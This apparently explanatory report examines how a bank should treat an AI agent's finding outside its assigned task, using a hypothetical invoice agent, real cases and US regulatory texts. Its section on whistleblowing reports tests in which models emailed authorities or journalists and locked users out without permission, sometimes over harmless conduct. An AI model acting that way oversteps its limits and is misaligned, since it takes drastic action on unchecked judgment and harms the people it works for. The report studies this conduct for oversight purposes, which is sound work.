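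The tool also produced made-up contract values. ProPublica found that it had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. A clerk with access to the department's contract records could have found a contract's actual value in a minute or two. Anyone who sorted the list by value should also have been suspicious of so many identical figures.

A newer model would probably do better on some of this, because current systems can read a long contract in full and may produce fewer false prices. But given the same instruction, it would still have to guess what "directly supporting" meant, and it would give more persuasive reasons for its guesses.

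How much the department relied on the tool is in dispute. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them. One paid for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, replied that VA employees carry out multiple reviews before the department cancels or reduces any contract, and that it was reviewing all 76,000 of its contracts, whether or not the tool had marked them. Lavingia said he was sure the tool had made mistakes and that he would never advise anybody to run his code and simply follow its output.

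Others doubted the reviews. ProPublica quoted Scott Amey, general counsel of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, as saying that the department's "stonewalling" gave no reason for confidence that anyone had done the necessary work. Senator Richard Blumenthal and other lawmakers questioned how the VA had used AI to assess contracts, although Blumenthal also said that AI holds promise if people use it thoughtfully.

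The public evidence doesn't show how carefully staff reviewed the 2,000 marked contracts. The two dozen known cancellations are about 1% of the total. One would expect that rate if staff had read the list carefully and rejected nearly all of it, but also if the department had only just started or if reporters could trace only a few of the cancellations. It would help to have records of who reviewed each cancelled contract, which documents that person opened, and how many marked contracts the department decided to keep. Given the experiments on automation bias, it would also help to know whether reviewers saw the label first.

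Nobody has calculated the total loss. A calculation would have to weigh what the department saved on the cancelled contracts against delayed research, worse care or the cost of buying a service again. Such harm is spread thinly and may never be recorded. The errors became known only because ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts.

### Findings that people checked first

In software security, by contrast, people who receive a report of a flaw can usually test it before they act. In autumn 2024, Google researchers used an AI agent called Big Sleep to search for flaws in SQLite, a database program inside most phones and web browsers. The agent found a memory error that an attacker might have exploited. The researchers reported it to SQLite's developers, who confirmed and fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release.

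The developers could act on Big Sleep's report without first deciding whether to trust the agent. A report of this type can include an input that makes the program fail, and anybody with a copy of the program can test that input. If the program crashes, the flaw is real, regardless of how the agent found it or whether its explanation makes sense. The fix also took little work and was easy to undo, so the developers would have lost little if the flaw had turned out to be harmless.

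AI tools can also produce many worthless findings. In 2025, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fixed around 50 bugs after a researcher sent them results from AI tools. But that year they also received so many worthless reports, a good number evidently written by AI, that fewer than one in 20 reports submitted for a reward described a real security flaw. They stopped paying rewards in January 2026.

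Someone has to spend time checking reports, even when each check is easy. If a maintainer spends two hours on each report and one in 20 is real, finding each real flaw takes 40 hours. For volunteers, that may be more time than the flaw is worth. A bank with $400 million at stake can afford the work. It can also check the claim about past defaults against its repayment ledger, which is almost as direct a test as seeing whether a program crashes, but it has no such test for the claim about future defaults.

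### The limits of case evidence

These four disasters do not show that acting early usually ends badly, because people investigate heavy losses and rarely investigate successes. Suppose 200 firms act on unchecked findings, 20 of them lose heavily, and reporters investigate five of the losers and none of the other firms. Readers will know of five cases, all failures. They might know of the same five if 100 firms had lost heavily. A firm therefore cannot use published cases to tell a 10% risk from a 50% one, and needs other evidence to estimate the odds.

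Firms that were harmed by waiting are even harder to find. If a bank spends two months checking a warning that proves correct, and its borrowers fail in the meantime, it will probably record the loss as ordinary bad lending, and no news report will attribute the loss to the delay.

Some mistakes also stay hidden from the people who made them. Zillow found out that it had overpaid for homes because it had to resell them. Selling its loans would not show the hypothetical bank that it had made a mistake. If the borrowers who changed processor turn out to be sound, the buyer collects the repayments and the profit, while the bank may go on believing that it avoided losses and may even trust the agent more next time.

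Hindsight also makes the trader's email about keeping up the pressure look damning, but impatient emails to model reviewers are probably common at banks where nothing went wrong. To tell whether such pressure predicts bad models, someone would have to compare how common these emails are at banks with and without model failures.

Whoever writes a case report may also have an interest in its conclusions. Fortune (2013) reported that Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the SEC, was sceptical of JPMorgan's internal review. The bank had used outside law firms, but Pitt thought this made no difference as long as its own employees directed the work. He said the review should have established how the bank dismantled the risk models meant to protect it. The task force was nevertheless candid about the spreadsheets, and an embarrassing admission deserves more trust than a claim that the directors did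 nothing wrong. Zillow's statements about unpredictable prices and the VA's statements about multiple reviews defend the organisations that made them, so they deserve less trust.

The cases are a better guide to how organisations behave than to how today's AI systems do. A spreadsheet, a price forecast and a set of fixed rules produce different errors from a language model, and the VA tool ran on models that were already old in 2025. Thorough accounts also take time, so the most informative reports on the agents firms are using in 2026 may not appear for some years. JPMorgan's task force reported about a year after the trades, and Michigan's full error rates emerged almost four years after MiDAS began operating.

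Meanwhile, a firm can collect its own evidence, provided it tracks the outcomes of the findings it rejected as well as those it acted on. For the loan sale, the bank could require the buyer, as a condition of the sale, to report which of the 300 borrowers default over the next two years. That information would come too late to prevent a bad sale, but it would show whether the agent had been right.

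## Findings outside the system's assigned task

JPMorgan's risk model failed at measuring risk, and Zillow's forecasts failed at pricing homes, the tasks their owners had assigned them. The hypothetical bank's agent was assigned to match invoices, but its note is about which borrowers default. The bank should trust such a finding less than one it asked for, but it should not discard the note.

### What an out-of-scope finding lacks

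The bank tested the agent only on matching, and an error rate that is harmless for matching can make an estimate of defaults badly wrong. If the agent handles 50,000 invoices a month and gets 99.8% right, it makes 100 mistakes, which clerks can correct. But its finding about the 300 borrowers who changed processor might rest on 11 defaults where 6 would be usual. If the agent counts a missed payment as a default, the five extra defaults could all come from matching mistakes that made payments look missed.

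The bank also collected the data for a different purpose. Invoice records contain what a clerk needs to match a payment, but they may not show that a loan officer agreed to let a borrower pay late. They can also leave borrowers out. Suppose 400 borrowers changed processor and 8 of them defaulted, the usual 2%. If 100 of the others have since repaid their loans and dropped out of the file, the agent sees 8 defaults among 300 borrowers, or 2.7%. This would not matter if other borrowers dropped out at the same rate, but someone who only wanted invoices matched would have had no reason to check whether they did.

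Using the records in this way may also conflict with what the bank has told its customers. According to National Law Review, the privacy risks that the OCC identifies include AI tools that infer information nobody provided or use data in ways inconsistent with existing privacy policies. A borrower who shared payment records so that the bank could track collateral may not have expected the bank to use them to rate the borrower's credit.

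An assigned analysis usually has a plan, so a reviewer can count the comparisons it involved. Because the agent searched without a plan, a reviewer would need a log of the search to correct for patterns that arose by chance.

No one is responsible for the finding, either. The head of operations is accountable for invoice matching, and the credit department may not know that the agent exists. Each could reasonably assume that the other is looking into the note.

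### Why the bank should not ignore it

People often discover important things while working on something else. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a compression tool called xz Utils, in which somebody had hidden a back door that could have given an attacker control of a vast number of servers. Login security was not his task, but he reported the problem to the maintainers of the affected Linux systems, who withdrew the faulty versions before most users had installed them.

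Freund's discovery became famous because he was right, and nobody counts the odd delays that engineers investigate without finding a problem. But an unexpected finding can be worth checking even if it is probably false. In the earlier example, a pattern like the agent's had a 14% chance of being real. Comparing the note with the repayment ledger might take six hours, which is little work when $400 million of loans may be at risk.

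If the bank ignored the note and it turned out to be true, the bank could no longer claim that it had no warning, because the note would be in somebody's inbox.

### What the US texts ask

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies write that using a model beyond its intended purpose "introduces additional uncertainty and risk." They say it is sound practice to consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and to review existing controls.

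For example, a bank might want to rate trucking firms with a scorecard built on restaurant loans. It would first test the scorecard on past trucking loans, then check whether the credit limit used for restaurants was still low enough. The clause does not formally cover the invented agent, since the guidance excludes agentic AI. It is also written for cases where someone at the bank decides to extend a model's use. In the invented case, the agent moved into a new use by writing the note, before anyone had made that decision.

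The OCC's 2026 framework comes closer to covering findings outside a system's assigned task. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC writes that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it becomes "customer-facing or decision-relevant". An agent's incidental observation about payment processors becomes decision-relevant when a manager puts it in a proposal to sell loans.

The OCC also writes that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". A good result does not show that the control worked. If an agent with no authority to move money transfers $10,000 to the correct account, the bank has still learned that the agent can move money, and the agent may choose the wrong account next time.

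However, the same principle could discourage useful reports if applied too broadly. A team that is penalized whenever its agent mentions something unexpected will soon tell the agent not to. It helps to separate three acts that "activity" could cover: noticing a pattern, reporting it and acting on it.

A bank would find it hard to forbid an agent from noticing patterns in the data it processes. An agent that matches payments to invoices has to register which payments are missing, and it may see that many of them involve borrowers with a new processor. The bank can forbid the agent from opening other files to pursue the idea by limiting its access. Crowell & Moring advise that banks may need purpose statements and activity records to assess whether an agent stayed within its authority. In the invented case, the bank might be able to tell from these records whether the agent came across the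 pattern while matching invoices or went looking for it.

The bank can permit an agent in advance to report findings outside its assigned task. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a purpose statement could separate what a system may do alone from what calls for "review, approval, abstention, or escalation", and that the bank could state these limits in terms it can test. A statement that the agent "assists with receivables" would be hard to test. A better one would name the two sets of records the agent may read, allow it to change only the field that records a match, and require it to send any other observation to a named person. The agent's approved purpose would then include sending that person a brief note about a matter outside its assigned task.

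Acting on a finding is different because it can affect people before anyone has checked the finding. If the agent lowered a borrower's credit limit because of the pattern, the bank should treat that as a control failure, even if the borrower later defaulted.

### Suspicious activity reports

US banks have an established procedure for unexpected findings about customers. According to the OCC's *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Program*, national banks must report suspected crimes that meet specified thresholds, and transactions over $5,000 that they suspect involve money laundering. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury.

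Software often raises the first alert, and an employee then looks for an innocent explanation. The reporting regulation on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers transactions that are out of character for a customer if the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts. A florist's unusually large cash deposits in the week after Valentine's Day might therefore trigger an alert but not need to be reported.

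The bank has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has not identified a suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to do so, but the OCC's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SAR)* limits the total to 60 days.

ABA Banking Journal (2017) answered a reader who asked whether this period starts when anyone at the bank learns of the activity or only when the specialist department does. It quoted the examiners' manual, under which the period starts when the organisation "knows or has reason to suspect" that the activity meets the definition of suspicious activity. BankersOnline's *Date of “Initial Detection” and the 30-Day SAR Clock* adds that a bank does not have to file just because an account needs review, even if the review takes a long time.

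Suppose software flags an account on 1 March, and an analyst concludes on 20 March that the payments are suspicious. The report is due within 30 days of that conclusion, by 19 April, which is 49 days after the alert. A bank could try to delay the deadline by leaving alerts unread, but the words "reason to suspect" limit this. If the alert would have made any competent reader suspicious, an examiner could argue that the 30 days began well before 20 March.

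Most alerts do not lead to a report. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, published figures from 19 members. These banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed roughly 640,000 reports, or 4%. Among the banks that tracked follow-ups from law enforcement, a median of about 4% of reports received one. Together, these rates imply about 16 follow-ups for every 10,000 alerts. The reports are probably more useful than this suggests, because the institute was campaigning for lighter rules and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

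The authorities can tolerate many weak reports because filing one does not punish anybody. The bank does not have to close the account, and it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. But banks often close accounts after repeated reports, and the customer is then harmed by a suspicion that nobody has confirmed and that they cannot answer.

These rules would apply if the agent's note had described apparent money laundering. The note alone would not require the bank to file a report, but someone would have to send it to the compliance department quickly. The actual note describes a default, which is not a crime, so it has no legal deadline.

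### Items that software flags in an audit

Auditors now use software to examine every transaction in a company's books instead of only a sample. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, amended its standards in June 2024 to cover such technology-assisted analysis. The changes affect AS 1105, on audit evidence, and a companion standard on how auditors respond to risk. They apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

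Under the amended standards, auditors who use criteria to select items for further investigation must consider what those items mean for the audit. An item might be a misstatement. It might also reveal a weak control or a risk the auditors had missed, or contradict the evidence behind their original plan.

Suppose a program compares 200,000 sales with shipping records and correctly finds 150 sales without a shipment. The auditors learn that 120 of them were software downloads, which need no shipping. The other 30 all date from the last two days of the quarter, so the company may have recorded sales early to meet a target. The auditors would need contracts and delivery dates to decide whether it did.

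When auditors rely on one procedure for more than one purpose, the PCAOB requires the procedure to achieve each one. The bank has the same difficulty, because a test designed to show that invoices match payments does not test credit risk, even if someone uses the results to assess credit risk.

Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who comes across a possible crime must inform the company's management and make sure that the audit committee knows. If the crime is material to the accounts and the company fails to take proper action, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to notify the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must tell the SEC. The auditor therefore reports outside the company only after people inside have had a chance to deal with the problem.

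### Genetic results from research

Medical researchers who analyse people's DNA to study one disease sometimes find a variant linked to another. A 1988 US law requires laboratories to be certified before they report an individual's results for use in diagnosis or treatment. Many research laboratories are not certified, so research programmes that return such results commonly have a certified laboratory confirm them before a doctor uses them.

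Confirmation matters because a test that works well for one question can fail badly at another. SNP chips are inexpensive tests that check preselected points in a person's DNA. *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* (Weedon et al., 2021) compared chip results with full sequencing for 49,908 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. The chips were more than 99% accurate for common variants, but only 16% of positive results were correct for variants that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people carry.

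The results were worse still for rare variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 that greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Only about 4% of positive results were correct. Some people who carry these variants have their breasts or ovaries removed, so a patient who trusted the chip could have had irreversible surgery for a variant she did not carry. She could not have relied on the chip's excellent record on common variants, just as the bank could not rely on a good record on invoices.

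Waiting for confirmation also has critics. Study participants may want the information, and some will never receive it if the researchers can't afford a second test. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies recommended letting research laboratories with a suitable quality control system return some results without the usual certificate.

Geneticists have decided in advance which unexpected findings deserve attention. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics published a list of 56 genes that laboratories should examine when they sequence a patient for some other reason, and it has since lengthened the list. It chose genes whose harmful variants doctors can do something useful about. A bank could make a similar list for its agents. Duplicate payments and signs of forged invoices would be obvious candidates, but a mere correlation between a borrower's habits and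 late payment might not belong on it.

### How the three fields compare

| | Who receives the finding | What happens before anyone relies on it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious activity** | The bank's compliance staff, then the Treasury | Investigators gather their own evidence | 30 days after the bank has reason to suspect, or up to 60 if there is no suspect |
| **Flagged audit items** | The audit team | Auditors investigate the items | Before the auditors sign their report |
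| **Genetic research results** | The researchers, then a certified laboratory | The laboratory repeats the test | Usually none |

In all three fields, reporting a finding takes less evidence than acting on it. For example, a banker can report a suspicion that a prosecutor would have to prove. Each field also has a recipient for findings designated in advance, which the invented bank lacked.

In two of the fields, the law sets deadlines for reporting a possible crime, probably because a criminal can keep moving money while a report is delayed. A bank usually has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, and a company's board has one business day to notify the SEC after the auditor reports to it under section 10A. Loans can also go bad while a note sits unread, so the invented bank should set its own deadline for reading its agent's notes. But none of this is a reason to sell the loans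 quickly, because the legal deadlines only require a report, not proof of a crime.

Confirmation also means different things in different fields. A second genetic test can show that a person carries a variant, but not that the person will fall ill. The repayment ledger is similarly limited because it covers only past defaults. Of the three fields, auditing is the closest model for the first part of the bank's inquiry, because auditors usually have to explain items in a company's own records.

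### What AI agents do when they find apparent wrongdoing

The most closely studied findings that AI agents have made outside their assigned tasks concern crimes and cover-ups. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an agent inside an invented drug company, with instructions that encouraged it to act boldly on its values. It found apparent evidence that the company had falsified clinical trial data and emailed US authorities without asking anyone. In similar tests with such strong prompts, the model sometimes locked users out of computer systems or wrote to journalists.

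Anthropic reported that earlier models had also done such things, but less readily. It warned that the behaviour could misfire if people gave an agent incomplete or misleading information. Anthropic has since released many newer models, so the test is weak evidence of how a current agent would behave. But it shows that an agent with email access can go from noticing something to acting on it in a single step.

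Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*. They gave models from several companies office tasks with staged evidence of misconduct in the files, then recorded whether the models reported it to outsiders without the user's knowledge. The reporting rate varied widely between model families. It rose substantially when the instructions urged the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex and when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

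That last result suggests that a bank could make an agent less likely to contact outsiders by giving it a clear procedure for raising concerns internally. Without one, an agent that can only read files and use email has few ways to respond to something alarming. The bank would still need to limit whom the agent can email.

Agents can also report conduct that is harmless. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program that uses one AI model to test others in simulated situations, and tried it on 14 models. Some tried to report a company even when its supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models may have been responding more to the familiar pattern of a whistleblowing story than to actual harm. An agent that reads thousands of loan files will find many that resemble the start of a fraud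 case, but most will involve no fraud.

All of these tests used invented companies, and a model may behave differently in real use than in a scenario it identifies as a likely test. Agrawal and colleagues found fewer signs of such identification than in comparable earlier tests, but they could not rule it out.

### Raising a concern or acting alone

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents on how they want their models to behave in this situation. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it has exhausted other options. For now, however, Anthropic wants Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, because it thinks that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes would do too much harm, and that society has no arrangements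 for handling such reports. Claude can still object in the conversation, suggest another course, ask for permission, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* reach much the same result for a different reason. They tell the assistant not to pursue goals of its own, and they list whistleblowing and vigilantism among the ways it might wrongly make itself an enforcer of law or morality. The assistant should still point out when a request seems to work against what the user wants. OpenAI's reason would apply even to a model with excellent judgment, whereas Anthropic's ban is a temporary concession to poor judgment and could end if that judgment improves.

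The main objection is that these rules can protect the guilty. If the only person an agent can talk to is the one falsifying the data, raising a concern only warns the culprit. A human auditor in that position would have a legal channel for reporting to the SEC, and Anthropic concedes that its rule may lead Claude to do less than an exemplary professional would.

The case for reviewing an AI agent's suspicions before they reach the authorities rests partly on error rates. Suppose agents carry out a million office tasks, of which 100 involve serious fraud. They recognise 90 of those, and they mistake innocent records for fraud in one of every 1,000 other tasks. If every agent wrote to the authorities, about 1,000 of the 1,090 accusations would be false. If each agent instead first told a compliance officer who dismissed 95% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, about 50 false and 81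 true accusations would remain.

An auditor can also interview people and ask for missing documents, which an agent often cannot do. When many companies use the same model, the same kind of harmless record may lead to the same mistaken accusation at all of them.

This reply is convincing if the firm has a compliance officer who is independent of the person under suspicion. It is not very convincing at a small firm whose owner is committing the fraud. The objection is therefore strongest against companies that deploy agents without giving them anyone else to tell, and those companies could fix the problem by giving the agents an email address for another contact.

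### What the agent should do with the loan finding

The hypothetical agent has found a possible credit problem and no evidence of a crime, so it has even less reason to contact anyone outside the bank. It should report the problem to the owner listed in the bank's inventory of AI uses, probably an operations manager. The credit risk department should automatically receive a copy, since the operations manager may not be able to judge a claim about defaults. If the pattern suggested operations staff were altering invoices, the report should go to internal audit instead.

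The finding should not go only to the loan manager whose bonus depends on low defaults, or only to someone who would earn a fee from the sale. The bank can set its own deadline for a first look, such as two working days.

The original note reported that the borrowers default "far more often" and recommended selling their loans. A better one might read:

> In the invoice records, 11 of the 300 borrowers who changed payment processor in the past six months have a missed payment (3.7%), compared with 2.0% of other borrowers. Loan numbers and dates are attached. New processors often use new reference numbers, so some of these payments may have arrived but not been matched. Nobody has compared these figures with the repayment ledger.

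This version defines the group, gives counts that a clerk can check, and puts the most likely mistake where a busy reader will see it. It leaves out the story about businesses short of cash. The bank should automatically attach a log of the agent's searches instead of relying on the agent's own summary.

When the note arrives, the owner should save the log, the agent's instructions and the underlying model's version before a vendor's update changes the system. National Law Review recommends preserving prompts and activity logs as part of a bank's response to AI incidents. Doing the same for a surprising finding would be sensible, even before anyone has decided whether the agent broke a rule. The person checking the ledger should at first receive only the question, for the reasons the experiments on reviewers suggest.

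The agent should do nothing else with its finding. It should not open personnel files or loan contracts to test its idea, write to the borrowers, or look for a buyer. It also should not add a label such as "high risk" to the borrowers' records. Another system might read the label and reduce their credit, and a loan officer who saw it later could not tell that it came from an invoice program. The agent can keep matching invoices, and any payments with unfamiliar reference numbers should go to a clerk as usual.

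If the ledger confirms the pattern, the bank may want the agent to look for risky borrowers regularly. That would be a new use, which somebody should approve separately. The agent's owner would rewrite the purpose statement, check that the bank is allowed to use payment records this way, and test the agent on past loans whose outcomes the bank already knows. One correct note about payment processors would justify running that test, but the agent would still have to pass it.

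## How much review a finding needs before action

The bank that receives the agent's note can sell the loans immediately, review the claim first, or do nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the claim is to be true, how much the bank would gain or lose by selling, and how much waiting would cost. A short calculation can combine these factors.

### The cost-benefit calculation

Suppose a buyer offers the bank $380 million for the loans. If the agent's claim is false, the loans are worth their full $400 million, and the bank loses $20 million by selling. If the claim is true, they are worth only $320 million, and the bank gains $60 million by selling. These figures and those below are invented, except the chance that the claim is true, which comes from the earlier calculation for a pattern that has passed only the original search. Amounts below are in millions of dollars.

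- *p*, the chance that the finding is true: 0.139
- *G*, the gain from acting if it is true: 60
- *L*, the loss from acting if it is false: 20
- *D*, the cost of delay if it is true: 5
- *c*, the cost of the review: 0.2
- *s*, the share of true findings that pass the review: 0.8
- *f*, the share of false findings that pass: 0.05

Doing nothing counts as zero, so the other two options show how much better or worse the bank does than if it simply kept the loans:

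Acting now = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Reviewing first = *ps*(*G* − *D*) − (1 − *p*)*fL* − *c*

Among 1,000 banks with notes like this one, about 139 have true notes and 861 have false ones. If every bank sells at once, those with true notes gain 60 each and those with false notes lose 20 each, for an average loss of about 8.9. If every bank reviews first, 111 true notes pass and their banks gain 55 each after the delay, while 43 false notes pass and their banks lose 20 each. The average bank then gains about 5.1 after paying for the review.

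The table shows what happens when one input changes.

| | Acting now | Reviewing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −8.9 | +5.1 | Review |
| Delay costs 40 | −8.9 | +1.2 | Review |
| The review passes 40% of false findings | −8.9 | −1.0 | Do nothing |
| The review passes everything | −8.9 | −9.8 | Do nothing |
| *p* is 0.4 | +12.0 | +16.8 | Review |
| *p* is 0.9 | +52.0 | +39.3 | Act now |

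A review that approves everything is worse than no review, because the bank pays for it, waits for it and then makes the same mistakes. The price of a review that catches mistakes hardly matters here, since the bank could spend $5 million instead of $200,000 and still come out slightly ahead of doing nothing.

With the original figures, acting now is the best choice only if *p* is above about 0.54. Below about 0.03, the review isn't worth its cost. If delay costs the bank 40, the threshold for acting now falls to about 0.30, which is still above 0.139.

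### Deadlines and second rounds

If the buyer's offer expires on Friday and no review can finish by then, the bank can only sell or do nothing. Selling is better when *p* is above 0.25, so at 0.139 the bank should let the offer lapse. Under US guidance, an urgent business need can justify using a model early, but it would not change this result, because a deadline does not make the claim more likely to be true.

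The bank might also pay the buyer to keep the offer open during a review. A review is worth about $5.1 million to the bank, so it could pay nearly that much and still do better than by walking away.

The bank can use the same calculation to decide when to stop checking. A finding that passes one test on fresh data has about a 72% chance of being real, and the delay for that test has already cut the gain from $60 million to $55 million. A second round would catch some false findings but also throw out a fifth of the true ones. If it would also cut the gain by another $5 million, the bank should act without it whenever the chance that the finding is real is above about 55%, so one round is enough. If a mistaken sale would cost $200 million instead of $20 million, the threshold rises to about 93%, and the bank should run the second round.

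### Where the numbers come from

The $60 million gain is the input that most needs checking. In the better-worded version of the note, 3.7% of the borrowers who switched had missed a payment, against 2.0% of other borrowers. If those are yearly default rates that last for three years, and the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, the extra defaults cost about $10 million, so the loans are worth roughly $390 million. Selling them for $380 million would lose money even if the agent were right. For the loans to be worth only $320 million, an extra 40% of the balance would have to default.

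This takes a few minutes to work out and could settle the matter before anyone checks the ledger. It also lowers *p*, which has to be the chance of a difference that large, not of any difference.

The values of *s* and *f* depend on how much fresh data the bank can find. With 300 new switchers, a test that requires at least 11 defaults gives roughly the values used here if the true default rate among switchers is 4.5%. With only 100, the bank would expect two defaults at the usual rate and would have to require at least five to keep *f* near 0.05. About 47% of true findings would then pass, and the value of reviewing would fall from $5.1 million to about $2.5 million.

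The record of earlier notes is a better source for *p* than the agent itself. If the bank asked the agent and it answered "90%", the formula would favor selling without a review, so the agent would in effect have decided whether anyone should check its work. If staff checked 30 earlier notes and confirmed 12, then 0.4 is a reasonable starting point for the next one, although with so few notes the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. Even at 59%, the case for skipping the review is weak.

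### Ruin, other people and the law

The formula compares averages, which is a poor guide if one loss could destroy the firm. Suppose a bank with $100 million of capital has a 90% chance of gaining $50 million and a 10% chance of losing $200 million. On average it gains $25 million, but it has a 10% chance of failing. A bank should first set a maximum loss, then use the formula only for choices that can't lose more than that.

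*G* and *L* also include only the bank's own money. A new owner might refuse to renew a sound borrower's credit line, and the borrower's staff could lose their jobs, but none of this would appear in the bank's accounts. Michigan's false fraud findings harmed claimants greatly while costing the unemployment agency little at first. The bank could add an estimate of such harm to *L*, though people outside the bank may reasonably object to having harm to them priced this way.

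A bank may not weigh its legal duties against expected profit. Crowell & Moring point out that using AI changes neither a bank's existing obligations nor the standard for violating them. For example, Hsu (2024), in *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, cites a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as requiring specific and accurate reasons for a credit denial even when the lender relies on an opaque AI model. A lender that denied credit because of an unchecked pattern would have trouble giving an accurate reason.

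### Precautions the bank can reverse

The bank also has milder options than selling the loans, such as pausing new lending to the 300 borrowers for 30 days while it checks the ledger. The formula for acting now applies to these too, with smaller stakes. Suppose the pause saves $1 million of bad lending if the claim is true and costs $100,000 in lost interest if it is false. At a *p* of 0.139, the pause has an expected value of about $50,000. That value is positive at any *p* above about 9%, so a precaution can make sense on evidence far too weak to justify a sale.

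Now suppose 30 sound borrowers needed credit that month and each lost $20,000 because they couldn't get it. If we count their losses, the pause has an expected cost of about $460,000, even though the bank can lift it at any time.

Regulators may also object to precautions, including extra approvals, which many bankers would regard as the mildest precaution available. In December 2025, the OCC's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Releases Preliminary Findings* (2025) faulted the nine largest national banks it supervises for how they had treated certain lawful businesses between 2020 and 2023. The criticism covered both policies that restricted access to banking and policies that required "escalated reviews and approvals" before a customer could get a service.

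The review followed a presidential order on fair banking. Its findings were preliminary, and some of the banks denied the charge. It was largely about whole industries, such as coal and firearms, and one bank had cited its values as the reason. A pause based on credit risk is easier to defend. But changing payment processor is a lawful business decision, and to defend the pause the bank would need evidence that businesses that switch are riskier, which it does not yet have.

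Precautions that don't involve the borrowers avoid these problems and can't cause the defaults the agent predicted. The bank could set aside more money for losses, ask the buyer for an extension, or have someone read the loan files that week.

When a precaution affects borrowers, the bank should set an end date and name the person who will lift it. Otherwise, a 30-day pause can last for months because nobody is responsible for ending it. The bank also needs a list of everyone affected. Steptoe advises banks to consider whether they can identify affected customers and correct mistakes after an AI failure, and banks need the same ability when a precaution turns out to be unnecessary.

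### Payments and cyberattacks

In some settings, waiting for a review would defeat the purpose of the review. When a criminal tricks someone into sending a payment, the money may soon move through several accounts. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) asks banks to freeze stolen funds through a process called the financial fraud kill chain. According to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, the centre handled 3,900 such incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted theft, or 58%.

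In the 3,574 incidents involving domestic transfers, victims lost $833 million and IC3 froze $507 million, or 61%. By subtraction, losses in the remaining incidents, presumably international, averaged about $1 million each, and IC3 froze about 53% of the money. IC3 tells victims to contact their bank as soon as they recognise the fraud. These totals don't separate early reports from late ones, so they don't show how quickly the chance of recovery falls.

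Suppose software flags a $20,000 payment that has a 1-in-100 chance of being a scam, and a day's hold would cost an honest customer $100 in inconvenience. Holding the payment saves $200 on average and costs $99. The bank should hold it before calling the customer, even though 99 in 100 such holds will be mistakes. But if the payment is a deposit on a house and a day's delay could cost the buyer $5,000, the bank should hold it only if the chance of fraud is above 20%.

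Placing a hold lets a reviewer decide later what to do with the money, while releasing it may be final. The OCC's list of critical AI uses accordingly includes releasing a fraud hold but not placing one. The sale in the loan case resembles a release, so the payment fraud example supports taking quick precautions but not selling quickly.

Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to make the transfer. The sending and receiving firms share the liability. Customers used to bear most of these losses, but firms now have to consider them when deciding whether to let a payment through.

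The evidence on the results is mixed. Reuters reporter Phoebe Seers writes that losses from this type of fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, and that banks returned £354.3 million to victims. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts reimbursement at 88% of the losses covered by the rules in their first year, but the head of economic crime at UK Finance, which represents the firms that pay, argues that reimbursement isn't stopping the fraud. By contrast, Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent report, published by the UK payments regulator, that credits the regulator's policies with net benefits and lower fraud losses in their first year. Both accounts could be right if losses would have risen further without the rules.

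Similar reasoning applies to cyber defence. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026) reports the OCC's view that AI is increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks on banks. If monitoring software detects a laptop copying customer files to an unknown server, the bank should let it disconnect the laptop before anyone investigates. If the alarm is false, one employee loses an hour's work. Shutting down online banking because of the same alarm could stop thousands of people from paying their rent, so a person should make that decision, and staff should already have tested a fallback.

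### A review sequence for the loan sale

For the sale itself, the bank has time for a proper review. The steps below start with checks that take little effort and could end the process early. Steps labeled "standard" are practices that US guidance describes for models, and those labeled "inference" follow from the evidence on statistics, AI analysts and reviewers. Even the "standard" steps are voluntary, and that guidance excludes agentic AI.

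| Step | Who does it | Evidence it leaves | Result that stops the process | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Record the search** | The agent's owner in operations | Activity log, prompts, model version, number of comparisons | No usable log, unless fresh data are available | Part standard (documentation), part inference (counting comparisons) |
| **2. Reproduce the result** | A credit analyst who has not seen the agent's figures | Written definitions and separate code | The analyst can't find the difference | Inference |
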